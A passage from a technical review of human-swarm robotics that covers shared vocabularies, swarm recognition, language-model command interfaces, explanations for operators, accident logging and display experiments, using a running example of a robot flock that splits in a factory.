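A possible compromise is to let the robots coordinate locally and give the operator a central summary. In the University of Southampton's *Trustworthy human-swarm partnerships in extreme environments* project, algorithms estimated the state of the swarm and recommended actions to the operator. The researchers evaluated the system's trustworthiness in a user study on a simulation platform, so this design is further along than most of the others, but the project's overview gives no results.

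Abbass and Hunjet suggest a middle layer instead. In their version of shepherding, an operator gives orders to a few capable "sheepdog" robots, which guide many simple ones. This gives the operator fewer machines to understand. A sheepdog also needs a model of the flock to predict how it will respond, and that model could supply the operator's summary. UNSW, the Australian university where they work, advertises a fully distributed system of this kind that can grow to any size, but gives no evidence for this.

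If the central summary fails in the factory, the robots can still avoid obstacles and stay with their neighbours, but the operator can no longer tell whether they are doing what the mission needs. The robots would then have to follow limits agreed in advance, such as an order to stop at the far wall and wait for contact. Each robot must be able to check these limits with its own sensors. A robot can detect a wall, but no robot can sense that the flock has divided, so it cannot obey an order to stop when that happens.

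## How can people and swarms share a vocabulary?

An operator thinks about groups, goals and threats, while a robot's program works with positions and vectors and has no equivalent of "the flock" or "divides". Software therefore has to convert one set of terms into the other.

In *JSwarm*, Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet (2022) divide the problem into three levels. A robot's controller works with forces, its reasoning software with goals and plans, and its messages to people are statements. They argue that every statement at one level should have an exact equivalent at the others, so that an operator's request keeps its meaning when the robot turns it into movement. The conversion also has to be fast. In their example, the controller acts once a second, the planner makes a new plan every 5 seconds, and the robot sends an explanation every 20 seconds. If each explanation took 25 seconds to compose,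 the software would fall behind and have to leave some actions unexplained.

### Describing the divided flock

An ontology is a formal, machine-readable list of concepts and the relations between them. A small one for the flock in the factory might contain four concepts (robot, group, obstacle and behaviour) and five relations:

| Relation | How software establishes it | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
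| A robot *is a neighbour of* a robot | They are within 10 metres of each other | Each robot has neighbours only on its own side |
| A robot *belongs to* a group | A chain of neighbours connects it to the other members | 25 robots belong to West and 15 to East |
| A group *is separated from* a group | No robot in one has a neighbour in the other | West is separated from East |
| An obstacle *lies between* two groups | It crosses the line between their centres | The rubble lies between West and East |
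| A group *performs* a behaviour | Its robots are running that program | Both groups perform flocking |

Software can derive new statements from these. If the ontology also contains the rule that cohesion acts only between neighbours, the software can infer that no cohesion acts between West and East. An operator who asks why the groups are not rejoining can get that answer in the same terms as the question. If the operator commands the groups to reunite, the software can check whether the goal has been met by testing whether "West is separated from East" is now false.

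Abbass and Hunjet expect that an ontology could let a system explain its decisions in concepts the operator already knows and reword the explanation for someone with different expertise. People could also use the same concepts to diagnose unwanted behaviour. Abbass and Hunjet's own ontology, for shepherding, sorts what robots can do into the actions and tactics of individuals and of teams. For example, splitting and merging are team actions, and herding is a team tactic.

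This scheme would mislead the operator in the factory. Abbass and Hunjet define a team action as something a team can do to produce an effect, and their entry for splitting describes a team that "needs to split". Listing the factory event as an action would wrongly suggest that the flock planned it. The ontology would need another concept for things that happen to a team.

Two vocabularies can also define the same word differently. Abbass and Hunjet define groups as merged once the radius of the combined team is below a threshold. Suppose that threshold is 12 metres, and one robot from each side comes within 10 metres of the other while the groups' centres are still 24 metres apart. There is now one group under the table's rule, but there are still two under the radius rule, because the centre of the eastern group is 15 metres from the average position of all forty robots. An operator who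 reads "merged" has to know which rule the software uses.

### Two ontologies for people and swarms

Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass (2022) present *Onto4MAT* (Ontology for Generalised Multi-Agent Teaming), a general ontology for teams of people and artificial agents. They observe that the software supporting such teams has relied mainly on rules triggered by the mode of interaction. In their view, people can join a team of agents effectively only if both sides share a representation of their world, which requires formal definitions. They illustrate the general concepts with a swarm-shepherding scenario.

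*On the Premise of a Swarm Guidance Ontology for Human-Swarm Teaming* (Baxter, Hepworth and colleagues, 2022) points out that a swarm sends people information for making decisions, while people send back little more than the robots need to move. It proposes a "meta-ontology", a general framework for more specific vocabularies, so that the exchange can cover the reasoning on both sides. Much like the HST3-Architecture, the paper argues that transparency leads to shared understanding and situation awareness, which in turn lead to trust, but it starts a step earlier, with common terms that let each side interpret the other.

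One way to check an ontology is to write "competency questions" that a database built on it should be able to answer. *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State* (Beaumont, Yan and Collier, 2025) includes this among the guidelines for building ontologies. For the factory, one question would be "Which groups are separated from each other?" A correct answer shows that the terms cover the subject, but an operator who reads it may still not expect the groups to stay apart.

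Beaumont and colleagues consider agents that explain themselves to one another. For example, a car that brakes for a pedestrian might explain why to the car behind, which has not detected the pedestrian. They distinguish an implementation level, specific to one kind of software, a design level, with concepts such as beliefs and plans, and a domain level that any agent or person could use. Very different agents may have only the domain level in common. They say that preventing meaning from being lost or distorted between levels is still an open challenge.

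The factory example shows how this could happen. At the implementation level, a robot's cohesion vector points slightly west. At the design level, the robot is staying close to its neighbours. At the domain level, the message might be "holding together", which describes each half of the flock correctly even though the flock as a whole has split.

### A language with three verbs

Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of Australia's Northern Territory, has only three main verbs: do, go and come. Speakers attach one of them to a root that carries a more specific meaning. In examples that Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet take from a grammar of the language, speakers combine "eat" with "go" to say that birds eat grass, "have" with "come" to say that someone brings something, and "see" with "do" to say that someone looks at us. They interpret "go" as movement away from a place, "come" as movement towards it,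 and "do" as no movement.

Many swarm rules consist of attraction and repulsion, so the same verbs can describe them. In the command language JSwarm, "come" stands for attraction, "go" for repulsion and "do" for staying put. A full sentence has a subject, a main verb, a supporting verb and an object, and the verbs can carry a place, a delay and a duration. For example:

`Dog1.Come((x=40,y=40).0.30).Collecting(NULL.0.20).Sheep5`

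This tells the first sheepdog robot to start now, reach the point (40, 40) within 30 seconds, and spend 20 seconds collecting the fifth sheep. JSwarm also has shorter sentences for intents, such as herding a flock, and for states, such as how long a dog has been driving the flock.

Abbass and colleagues give an example in a paddock 100 metres square. The flock is around the centre, at (50, 50), and one sheep has strayed to (20, 20). The dog is in the top left corner, which is (0, 100) if the bottom left is (0, 0). The commands and the collection point below are theirs, and the arrows are worked out from the positions.

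1. The intent is `Dog.Do.Collecting.A`, where A is the stray. "Do" adds no movement, and "collecting" selects a behaviour from the dog's library.
2. The dog's software finds a collection point behind the stray, on the line from the flock's centre through the sheep. This point is (15, 15), about 7 metres beyond the sheep.
3. The next sentence is `Dog.Come(x=15,y=15).Collecting.CP`, where CP is the collection point. "Come" becomes an attraction along the arrow from the dog to that point, (15, −85). The software adds a repulsion from any sheep on the way, so that the dog goes round them.
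4. When the dog arrives, the stray's own rule applies, which in JSwarm is "go away from sheepdog". The arrow from the dog to the sheep is (5, 5), so the sheep moves towards the top right, where the flock is.
5. The dog now follows with `Dog.Come(x=50,y=50).Collecting.A`, an attraction to the flock's centre that keeps it behind the sheep.

The dog announces its current sentence every five seconds and whenever it changes behaviour. If it drifts out of position, it announces a new sentence with a new collection point. This gives the operator a running log of what the dog is doing and why.

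Abbass and colleagues describe the mapping between sentences and forces as one to one, but their examples use "go" in several ways. Besides repulsion, "go" describes a sheep taking random steps, a sheep keeping its previous velocity, and a sheep moving to a particular point to escape a dog. A reader has to look at the rest of the sentence to tell whether "go" means away from something or towards it.

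JSwarm works well for one dog, but a log of every robot would overwhelm the operator. If each of the forty robots in the factory sent a sentence every five seconds, the operator would receive 480 sentences a minute. As with any robot-by-robot explanation, none of them would mention the split. JSwarm does allow a whole herd to be the subject of a sentence, so a message could refer to Herd1 and Herd2, but other software would first have to detect that there were two herds.

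A log of actions also doesn't predict what the swarm will do next. Abbass and colleagues consider predictability less of a concern here because the task is simple and the mapping is direct. It would be more of a concern for the simulated swarms that can settle into either a flock or a torus under the same rules. Abbass and colleagues leave studies with people to future work, and warn against testing JSwarm in a simple scenario, where participants would see no need for explanations.

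### Recognising what kind of swarm it is

To name a group or its behaviour, software has to recognise it from the robots' movements. *Swarm Analytics* (Hepworth, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) does this with 42 measurements called information markers. All 42 are computed from positions alone, so the robots need no extra sensors. Some are as simple as average speed, while others estimate how much one robot's movement influences another's.

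One marker, predation risk, measures how exposed an agent is to the shepherd:

$$PR_i = \frac{1}{b_i}\cdot\frac{N}{n_i+1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents in the swarm and $n_i$ is the number of agent $i$'s neighbours. The software sorts the agents into bands by their distance from the shepherd, and $b_i$ is the agent's band, counting from the nearest. The number of bands is the square root of $N$, rounded up, so a swarm of 20 has five. In this swarm, an agent in the nearest band with four neighbours scores 1 × 20/5 = 4, and one in the furthest band with nine neighbours scores 1/5 × 20/10 = 0.4.

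Another marker measures how clear an agent's view of the shepherd is:

$$SA_i = \frac{1}{1 + \Theta_i\,\dfrac{d_{is}^2}{d_{ic}\,d_{cs}}}$$

Here, $\Theta_i$ is the number of agents in the way, $d_{is}$ is the agent's distance from the shepherd, $d_{ic}$ is its distance from the swarm's centre, and $d_{cs}$ is the distance from the swarm to the shepherd. An agent with nothing in the way scores 1. With three agents in the way and distances of 20, 5 and 16 metres, the score is 1/(1 + 3 × 400/80), or about 0.06. Hepworth and colleagues call this marker "situation awareness", but it does not measure an operator's awareness.

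They simulated swarms of 20 agents with one shepherd. The agents came in seven types, which differed in speed and in how strongly they responded to one another and to the shepherd. Seven swarms contained a single type and four were mixed. They then used a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, to try to identify the agents and swarms from their markers. The last column shows the score for always giving the most common answer, assuming each swarm supplied the same amount of data.

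| Task | Best test accuracy | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 7 agent types? | 88.7% | 27% |
| Which of 11 swarms? | 83.3% | 9% |
| One type or mixed? | 87.6% | 64% |

The tree clearly learned something, but these scores probably overstate how well it would do on a new mission. It did best with windows of 20 observations, each sharing 15 with the next. Hepworth and colleagues shuffled the windows before setting aside a fifth of them for testing, which left many test windows with near-copies in the training data. When neighbouring windows shared only five observations, accuracy on the 11 swarms fell from 83.3 to 57.3 per cent. Less overlap also means fewer windows to learn from, but adding more simulations brought no significant improvement, so the near-copies are the likelier cause. A fairer test would set aside whole simulation runs.

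Missing data is another weakness. In a version with 23 markers, replacing one marker, the variation in distance, with its average value cut the tree's F1 score, which reflects both missed and false identifications, from 81.0 to 47.7. An operator with a poor radio link could therefore get a wrong label for the swarm when the screen shows too little to check it.

A correct label would be useful because the best way to guide a swarm depends on its type. Hepworth, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Contextually Aware Intelligent Control Agents for Heterogeneous Swarms*, tried 25 combinations of collecting and driving tactics on the same 11 swarms, in 8,250 simulated trials. In one mixed swarm, a shepherd that collected the agent furthest from the herd succeeded in 33 per cent of trials, while one that collected the agent furthest from the goal succeeded in 87 per cent. In a swarm whose members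 strongly repelled one another, the rates were 37 and 100 per cent.

They then designed a shepherd that identifies the swarm from its markers and chooses a tactic to match. If it cannot tell which of the 11 swarms it is, it decides only whether the swarm is mixed and uses a tactic suited to that broader class. A display for operators could likewise show a broader label when the evidence is weak.

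These labels describe the kinds of robots in a swarm, not what has happened to it. The forty robots in the factory are all of one type before and after they divide, so the answer would still be "one type", which would not alert the operator to the division.

### Commands in plain language

Recent systems use language models to let people give commands in their own words. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) describes a system that accepts text, speech or direct remote control. Its modules work out the context and the user's intention, adapt the command to the robots' current state, and suggest the best way to communicate. The paper reports accurate interpretation and high user satisfaction in a preliminary evaluation, but satisfaction does not show whether users could predict how the swarm would respond to a command.

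A language model may also produce a command that the robots cannot or should not carry out. *CommandSwarm* (2026) guards against this in several steps. The system translates the user's words into English if necessary, and a classifier screens the request for safety. A language model then writes a behaviour tree, a branching plan that determines which action a robot takes next. The system instructs the model to use only actions from a permitted list. Finally, a conventional program checks the tree before it runs in a simulator.

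The permitted list is in effect a small shared vocabulary. The final check can show that a plan stays within it, but not that the plan does what the user meant. Suppose the operator in the factory says "bring the flock back together" and the list contains rendezvous, flocking and dispersion. The model might reasonably choose rendezvous. The plan would be safe and correctly written, but each half of the flock would gather at its own point, because no robot can sense a neighbour across the rubble.

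*Auto-HSI* (2026) lets each user create a vocabulary of gestures. The user demonstrates a hand gesture, marking its beginning and end with a closed fist, and describes in ordinary language the shape or motion it should produce. A language model then writes the code that runs on each robot. Users should find their own gestures easy to remember, but a second operator who takes over the swarm would have to learn them. Users also know only what they asked for, which may differ from what the generated code does when the swarm meets an obstacle.

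All three systems focus on turning a person's instructions into robot behaviour. An operator also needs reports from the swarm, and a fluent report could be as misleading as "holding together" if the software that generates it has not detected the split.

### Do shared terms produce shared understanding?

The case for a formal vocabulary depends on the assumption that people who use the same terms as the robots will understand them. It also depends partly on how its supporters define interpretability. Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet define it as a function that maps a sentence in one language to a sentence in another, so by their definition JSwarm is interpretable once the mapping exists. Finding out whether an operator understands the result requires a test with people.

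A shared vocabulary may help operators somewhat. A word like "separated" draws attention to a fact that is hard to see in forty moving dots, and precise terms let an operator ask precise questions. Yadav and colleagues also found that sheepdog buttons made control easier than a joystick did, although part of the improvement may have come from the software behind the buttons rather than the vocabulary.

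The main reason for doubt is that people read the terms in their everyday sense. In Abbass and Hunjet's ontology, "fleeing" means steering away from something that stands still, and "evading" means steering away from something that moves. An operator who reads that the robots are fleeing will probably look for an approaching threat. *Swarm Analytics* calls one type of agent "unwilling". The shepherd repels these agents exactly as strongly as the standard type, and they differ only in that they move more slowly and tolerate closer neighbours. An operator who took the label literally might push them harder, when they only need more time.

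The work on these vocabularies doesn't settle whether shared terms help operators. The abstracts of the two ontology papers mention no comparison of operators with and without the shared terms, *JSwarm* leaves such studies for later, and *Swarm Analytics* tested only software.

A direct test would give two groups the same display and the same amount of practice, but teach the formal terms to only one. Both groups would then predict what several swarms will do next. The trials should include terms whose everyday meaning and formal definition lead to different predictions. For instance, people who know only the everyday meaning of "split" may still expect a flock described that way to rejoin beyond the rubble.

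## What do operators need explained, and how can a swarm explain it?

Software can use a shared vocabulary to word its explanations, but designers still have to decide what it should explain. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn asked people who build and study swarms about this in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*.

### What experts would ask

The 26 participants in the online questionnaire had all worked in swarm robotics for at least a year. Nearly half were researchers, and just under a quarter worked in industry. They read about a drone swarm searching for survivors after a hurricane, then considered one failure in which the swarm suddenly stopped on its way to its destination and another in which it missed some of the casualties. They suggested explanations for each failure and listed the questions they would ask to diagnose it.

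| Subject | Explanations | Questions | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | How many of the robots agree? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Is the route free of collisions? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurately do robots exchange information? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why does this cluster have this task? |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the swarm's size? |

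Consensus and path planning account for 32 of the 57 questions. Many swarms pool their robots' observations to reach a decision, so the experts wanted to know how many robots had detected a casualty and which of its features they agreed on. They also asked for comparisons, such as why one cluster was better for a task than another, or what would happen if the two swapped.

The counts are a rough guide at best. They record mentions rather than people, and the categories overlap. For example, a question about radio bandwidth is under hardware. The scenarios also influenced the answers, since a missed casualty prompts questions about whether the robots agreed. In the factory, a report that all the robots agree on their heading could be as misleading as "holding together".

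The experts also said that explanations are hard to provide because reading one takes time in an emergency, more robots produce more irrelevant information, and poor communication can make an explanation outdated before it appears. One expert suggested hiding explanations that no longer match the swarm's state. Hiding them would leave an operator with a poor connection knowing even less, so it seems better to show each explanation with the age of its data.

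### Explanations from readable rules

If a robot acts on if-then rules, software can display the rule behind an action. A learning classifier system improves a collection of such rules by trial and error, so people don't have to write them by hand. One such system, XCS, learned to act as a shepherd and brought sheep to their destination in about as many steps as Strömbom's method, which alternates between collecting strays and driving the group.

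Each rule $k$ in XCS has a predicted reward, $p_k$, and a fitness, $F_k$, which reflects how accurate its predictions have been. Several rules may match the same situation, so the system scores each action $a$ by a weighted average over $M_a$, the matching rules that recommend it:

$$P(a) = \frac{\sum_{k \in M_a} F_k\,p_k}{\sum_{k \in M_a} F_k}$$

Suppose a shepherd robot is following the divided flock, and these invented rules match:

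- If any robot is more than 12 metres from the flock's centre, collect (reward 90, fitness 0.8).
- If the shepherd is south of the flock, collect (reward 50, fitness 0.2).
- If the flock has not reached the far wall, drive (reward 60, fitness 0.5).

Collecting scores 82 (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50) and driving scores 60, so the shepherd collects. The explanation is that the eastern robots are about 15 metres from the centre of the flock, beyond the 12-metre limit. The operator can also work out what would change the decision. With a limit of 16 metres, only the weaker rule for collecting would match, the score for collecting would fall to 50, and the shepherd would drive.

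This explains the shepherd's action but not why the flock divided, and it works only if the rules are available to read. *Solving the Shepherding Problem* (2021) reports that a model can learn when to switch between collecting and driving by imitating an expert. Such a model may not contain a readable rule, so "it collects when the flock is scattered" might only describe what observers usually see it do.

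### Explanations from logs

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) presents software that produces explanations from records of what each agent did. The software extracts the tasks each agent completed, in order. It then draws a diagram with one node per task, labelled with the agents that completed it, and arrows from earlier tasks to later ones. Finally, it removes redundant arrows.

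In the factory graph, one arrow leads from "entered the hall" (all 40 robots) to "passed west of the rubble" (25 robots), and another leads to "passed east of the rubble" (15 robots). No arrow connects these last two nodes, because the robots' separate logs don't show which group passed first. Both nodes lead to "reached the far wall".

The last node could mislead the operator into thinking the groups had reunited. The method assumes that agents complete a shared task together, so the node would list all forty robots even if the groups arrived minutes apart at opposite ends of the wall. A developer could prevent this by logging each group's arrival as a separate task.

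The software can also answer questions about when agents do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. To explain why the groups are not rejoining, it would compare the current situation with simulated runs in which they did rejoin and look for the smallest set of missing conditions. The answer might be that a western robot and an eastern robot must come within 10 metres of each other. If the logs left the order of events unclear, the software would add that the groups "may" also need to reach the wall first.

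In a study by Boggess and colleagues, 20 people used tables and ordering rules derived from the diagrams. They answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 when they used separate charts for each agent. In a second study, 21 people predicted behaviour in a search-and-rescue task with four agents, and did better with the new explanations on all three types of question. But the comparison favoured the new explanations because the older method left out uncertain conditions. Uncertain conditions can also dominate an explanation. In a warehouse test with four robots and 19 tasks, the software's answers to "when" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

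### Explanations from the state of the group

Explanations from single robots don't mention that the flock has split. *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) proposes an "assistant agent", a program that collects the robots' explanations, adds information that no single robot has, and filters the result. For the factory, it might produce this message: "The flock has split into groups of 25 and 15. They are not rejoining because no robot can sense one in the other group."

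This is a contrastive explanation, one that gives the reason an event happened instead of the one the person expected. It addresses the operator's mistaken belief that the groups will reunite.

In an online experiment, 90 people watched the same simulated parcel deliveries, with up to ten drones, in one of three versions. Those who saw contrastive explanations and a filter that adapted to the situation rated their understanding about 1 to 1.4 points higher, on five-point scales, than those who saw plain explanations and a fixed filter. But their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who had the adaptive filter with plain explanations, so the experiment does not show that the contrast itself helped. It also found no improvement in trust.

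As messages accumulate, the adaptive filter also shortens contrastive explanations to plain ones, so the words "instead of rejoining" could disappear when the operator is busiest.

### When explanations overload people

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studied drones that a person supervises and interrupts only when necessary. The drones are closer to a fleet than a swarm, since each follows its own program and a central air-traffic service coordinates them. But their operator, like a swarm's, may need several machines explained at once.

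Agrawal and Cleland-Huang first showed recorded missions to 26 students taking a course on drone software. When events happened simultaneously, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or verify all of them. The researchers then shortened the explanations. A label beside each drone now showed an event and the drone's response, such as flying lower and slower after detecting mist. A larger box with reasons and camera images appeared only when the drone's confidence was low.

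In a test of the new design, 78 online workers each watched one of five missions lasting about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In two of the missions, one drone detected a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. With brief explanations, 64 per cent of the workers understood both drones' actions, compared with only 48 per cent with detailed explanations.

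Each video had about 16 viewers, so this difference may reflect only two or three people. But it fits the students' difficulties and the workers' most common complaint, that things were happening too fast. Brief explanations did not reduce workload, though, with a median score of 86 compared with 84.5 for the detailed version.

People also tended to believe the drones' mistaken reports. When a single drone correctly reported mist, workers got 62.5 per cent of the questions about the mission right. When a single drone mistook an object for a person, they got 23 per cent right, and five of the seven experts accepted its mistake. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. But every video included explanations, so their experiment cannot show whether people would have been more sceptical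 without them.

### Choosing what to explain and when

Participants correctly reported about four details on average, so Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting an explanation to four. In the factory, these could be that the flock has split into groups of 25 and 15, that neither group can sense the other, that the groups will probably stay apart, and that the eastern data is 20 seconds old.

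They also recommend prioritizing explanations of uncertain actions and those that could endanger the mission. Relying on uncertainty is risky because a machine can be confident and wrong. In the video with brief explanations, the drone that reported non-existent mist had high confidence, so viewers received less evidence about its mistake.

An operator usually needs the group's behaviour explained, but an engineer looking for a fault needs to know why individual robots acted as they did. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* links the two levels with a virtual robot that the real ones cannot detect. Software places it at different points and records how the robots' program would make it move. Suppose the innermost robots of the two groups are 18 metres apart once they have passed the rubble. A virtual robot halfway between them would be 9 metres from each and respond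 to both, showing the operator that a real robot there could link the groups.

Designers must also choose between displaying explanations automatically and waiting for the operator to ask. Boggess and colleagues' software answers questions, which avoids interruptions, but an operator who still believes there is one flock won't ask why it split. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's interface displays explanations automatically because drone missions leave little time to ask. A sensible compromise for the factory would be to announce the split and give the reasons on request. A University of Southampton project aims to go further with a system that judges how critical a situation is and decides what to display, how, when and why.

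### What operators have been shown to use

The xSwarm questionnaire collected questions that experts would ask, and nobody has yet observed operators asking them of a working swarm. The experts' questions were most often about consensus, but none of the user studies described here tested an explanation of how robots reached agreement.

The information people check also depends on how busy they are. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, when there was one event, more than 80 per cent of workers checked the drone's video or wanted to. When there were two, only about 20 per cent reported looking at both videos. One participant spent the time checking that two drones would not collide and never verified a report of mist.

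Boggess and colleagues provide better evidence that people can use explanations, since their participants had to make predictions. But those participants answered a survey, and people in the other two studies watched recordings. None could send a command, so the results don't show whether an explanation would lead an operator to steer differently. Some newer control systems don't yet provide the information an explanation would need. *Auto-HSI* leaves feedback about the swarm's state to future work, and its participants could see all the robots from above, a view that operators in the field usually don't have.

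### Explanations that operators cannot act on

In the November 2026 report on disaster response, Longo repeats an older objection called the "transparency fallacy". A screen can meet a formal requirement for explainability by displaying reasons and confidence scores, but the explanation creates false assurance if the operator has no real way to check, contest or correct the decision.

Longo's main example is remote triage, in which drones help to decide which casualties need treatment first. In one study that Longo cites, drones' estimates of heart rate were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall, and a third of the recordings gave no usable result. An interface might reduce such readings to a triage category and a single confidence score for the operator to approve. If the category is wrong, the log shows that a human approved it, and the operator takes the blame for an error they could not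 have detected.

The same could happen in the factory if the screen showed a forecast, with 85 per cent confidence, that the groups would rejoin. The operator would need the robots' positions and the age of the data to check the forecast. To contest it, they would need a way to mark it as wrong and have the software re-evaluate it. To correct the problem, they would need a command that both groups could receive.

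Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's results support part of the objection, since people accepted false reports even when video was available. Operators need time to check a report as well as the means to do so. The objection is weaker when an explanation is meant only to help someone predict what the swarm will do. An operator who learns that the groups will stay apart can send rescuers to both sides of the rubble, even with no way to bring the robots back together.

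### Contesting decisions and reconstructing them

Longo proposes a display that shows when sensors conflict and marks any value the software has inferred. Operators should also be able to challenge unreliable data and override changes in the swarm's autonomy. They should receive short explanations during the mission and fuller ones afterwards, when they have time to examine them.

Reviewing a decision later requires a reliable record. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that stores sensor readings, motor commands, internal status and high-level decisions. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) drafts an open standard for it and suggests that the same data could help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?"

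Tamper-evident logs meet Longo's demand for records that nobody can secretly alter. A common method is to give each entry $e_i$ a code that depends on the entry and on the code before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, e_i)$$

Here $\Vert$ means that the two are joined, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that changes completely if the data changes. Suppose the log records that the two groups lost contact at 10:42, and someone later changes this to 10:47 to hide a late alert. The stored code no longer matches the entry. Recalculating that code would change every later code, so an investigator who holds a separate copy of the latest code can detect the change. The method cannot show that the original entry was accurate.

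A black box in each robot is not enough for a swarm. No robot recorded the split, so investigators would have to align forty clocks and combine forty logs to find it. Longo adds that the log should include what the operator could see when making a decision. In the factory, the log might show that the screen displayed only an average position and a spread, which would make it hard to blame the operator for missing the split.

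Investigators also need to hear from the people involved. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident staged with volunteers, one of whom wore a robotic exoskeleton. Other volunteers acted as investigators, interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and compared their accounts with the black-box data. An inquiry into the factory mission would need the operator's account too, since the robots' logs could not show that the operator was waiting for the groups to rejoin.

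## Do better displays and forecasts improve operators' understanding?

Besides explanations, the rest of the screen also affects what an operator understands. Walker found that people predicted a swarm's outline about as well from two ellipses as from 256 separate robots, but drawing outlines is not an operator's job. Other experiments varied the display while people carried out a mission, but few also tested whether those people understood the swarm.

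### Helping drones choose a site

Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) modelled the task in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* on how honeybees choose a new nest. Scouts inspect possible sites and return to recruit others, until enough of them support one site and the swarm moves there. Each operator supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones over a city. Each group had to find the best site within 500 metres of its base, move there, and then choose again from the new position.

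Drones that had inspected a site could favour it and recruit others at the base. Once 30 per cent of a group (60 drones) favoured the same site, the group committed to it, and at 50 per cent it moved. The operator had three commands:

- **Investigate** made ten uncommitted drones favour a site.
- **Abandon** told a group to ignore a site.
- **Decide** sent a group to a site immediately, but only if at least 30 per cent of its drones already supported it.

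Suppose 50 drones favour an excellent site and 55 favour a mediocre one closer to the base. The group may settle on the mediocre site unless the operator notices this and intervenes. The operator can order ten more drones to investigate the better site, which brings its support to 60, and then tell the group to decide.

The individual display showed all 800 drones as dots coloured by state. The abstract display showed each group as a rectangle with four parts, one for each state, and a part grew brighter as more drones entered that state. On both displays, a brighter green marked a better site, and operators could open windows with exact numbers.

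In a second paper on the same participants, Roundtree and colleagues also compared two decision models. With the consensus model, the drones could reach a decision by themselves. This model included a delay to offset the advantage that nearby sites have because drones return from them sooner. With the baseline model, the drones found and assessed sites but could not build agreement, so the operator had to do it for them.

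The analysis covered 56 people, 28 with each display. About once a minute, the researchers asked participants a question about the current situation, its meaning or what would happen next, such as whether support for a certain site would fall.

| Average result | Consensus, individual display | Consensus, abstract display | Baseline, individual display | Baseline, abstract display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
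| Perception questions correct | 58.6% | 91.7% | 80.0% | 94.1% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 72.3% | 88.4% | 65.2% | 91.4% |
| Prediction questions correct | 65.5% | 89.9% | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| Best site chosen | 75.0% | 88.4% | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Minutes per decision | 4.32 | 3.97 | 5.67 | 5.32 |

### Eight hundred dots or four rectangles

Operators with the abstract display answered more questions correctly at every level than those with the individual display, and chose the best site more often. In simulations without an operator, the consensus model chose the best site about 74 per cent of the time. Operators with the individual display made decisions faster but hardly improved on this rate. Those with the abstract display chose the best site 88 per cent of the time.

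The size of the advantage is uncertain because the comparison combined two separate experiments. Participants were not randomly assigned to a display: those at Oregon State University used the individual display, and those at Vanderbilt University used the abstract one. The Vanderbilt participants also tried a third decision model, some of them before the consensus trial, which gave those participants extra practice.

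The two groups may also have answered different mixes of questions. Roundtree and colleagues describe a set with five perception questions, but the lowest perception score with the abstract display was 66.67 per cent, which is impossible with five questions. Under both models, operators with the abstract display still did better at understanding and at choosing the best site, so the display probably helped.

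The abstract display did not make the screen less crowded. While answering questions, people using it had 31.4 per cent of the screen covered, compared with 30.1 per cent for the individual display, because they kept more windows open. Each window about a site took up 32,922 pixels, while the swarm's 800 dots took up 51,200 in total, so two windows covered more than the whole swarm. Roundtree and colleagues estimate that 16 of the 24 questions depended on information in the windows. Some of the apparent benefit of the abstract display's rectangles may therefore have come from the numbers in the windows.

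The results for usability were inconclusive. With the consensus model, people using the abstract display had a slightly lower overall workload (57 against 62 out of 100), but the difference was not significant, and their mental demand was significantly higher. People using the abstract display also told groups to abandon the best site more often (in 44 per cent of cases against 32 per cent), although this difference could be due to chance.

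Some operators repeatedly commanded the swarm to abandon the same site, although one command was enough. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that the display confused them. Drones received commands only at the base, and a few got lost when the base moved. These drones kept supporting the abandoned site, so its window still showed some support. Roundtree and colleagues recommend showing zero support as soon as the operator gives the command, because operators expect that. But this would hide that some drones had not received the command. The display could instead keep showing the remaining support and explain it with a message such as "3 drones have not received this order".

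Abstract displays do not suit every task. Roundtree and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people guided a swarm toward some places and away from others and did worse with abstract displays than with displays that showed every robot. The positions of individual robots matter more when a swarm has to fit through a gap than when the operator wants to know how many drones support a site.

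### When the operator has to build the agreement

On both displays, participants' predictions of the drones' behaviour were about 13 percentage points less accurate with the baseline model, but the difference was significant only on the abstract display. Everyone used the baseline model last, so practice should have improved their predictions with it.

Roundtree and colleagues suggest that the consensus model was easier to predict because it looked for the best site, as people expected. Another possible reason is that the drones' future behavior under the baseline model depended on the operator's next commands. An operator who had not yet decided what to do could not predict whether support for a site would fall.

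Greater involvement may have had benefits too. Perception scores with the individual display were 21 points higher under the baseline model, perhaps because people had to watch the drones closely to build agreement or because they had practised. With the abstract display, the share of correct choices rose from 88.4 to 92.9 per cent, but each decision took over a minute longer. A designer's choice of decision model may therefore depend on whether the priority is a predictable swarm or accurate choices by the operator.

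### Two operators and nine robots

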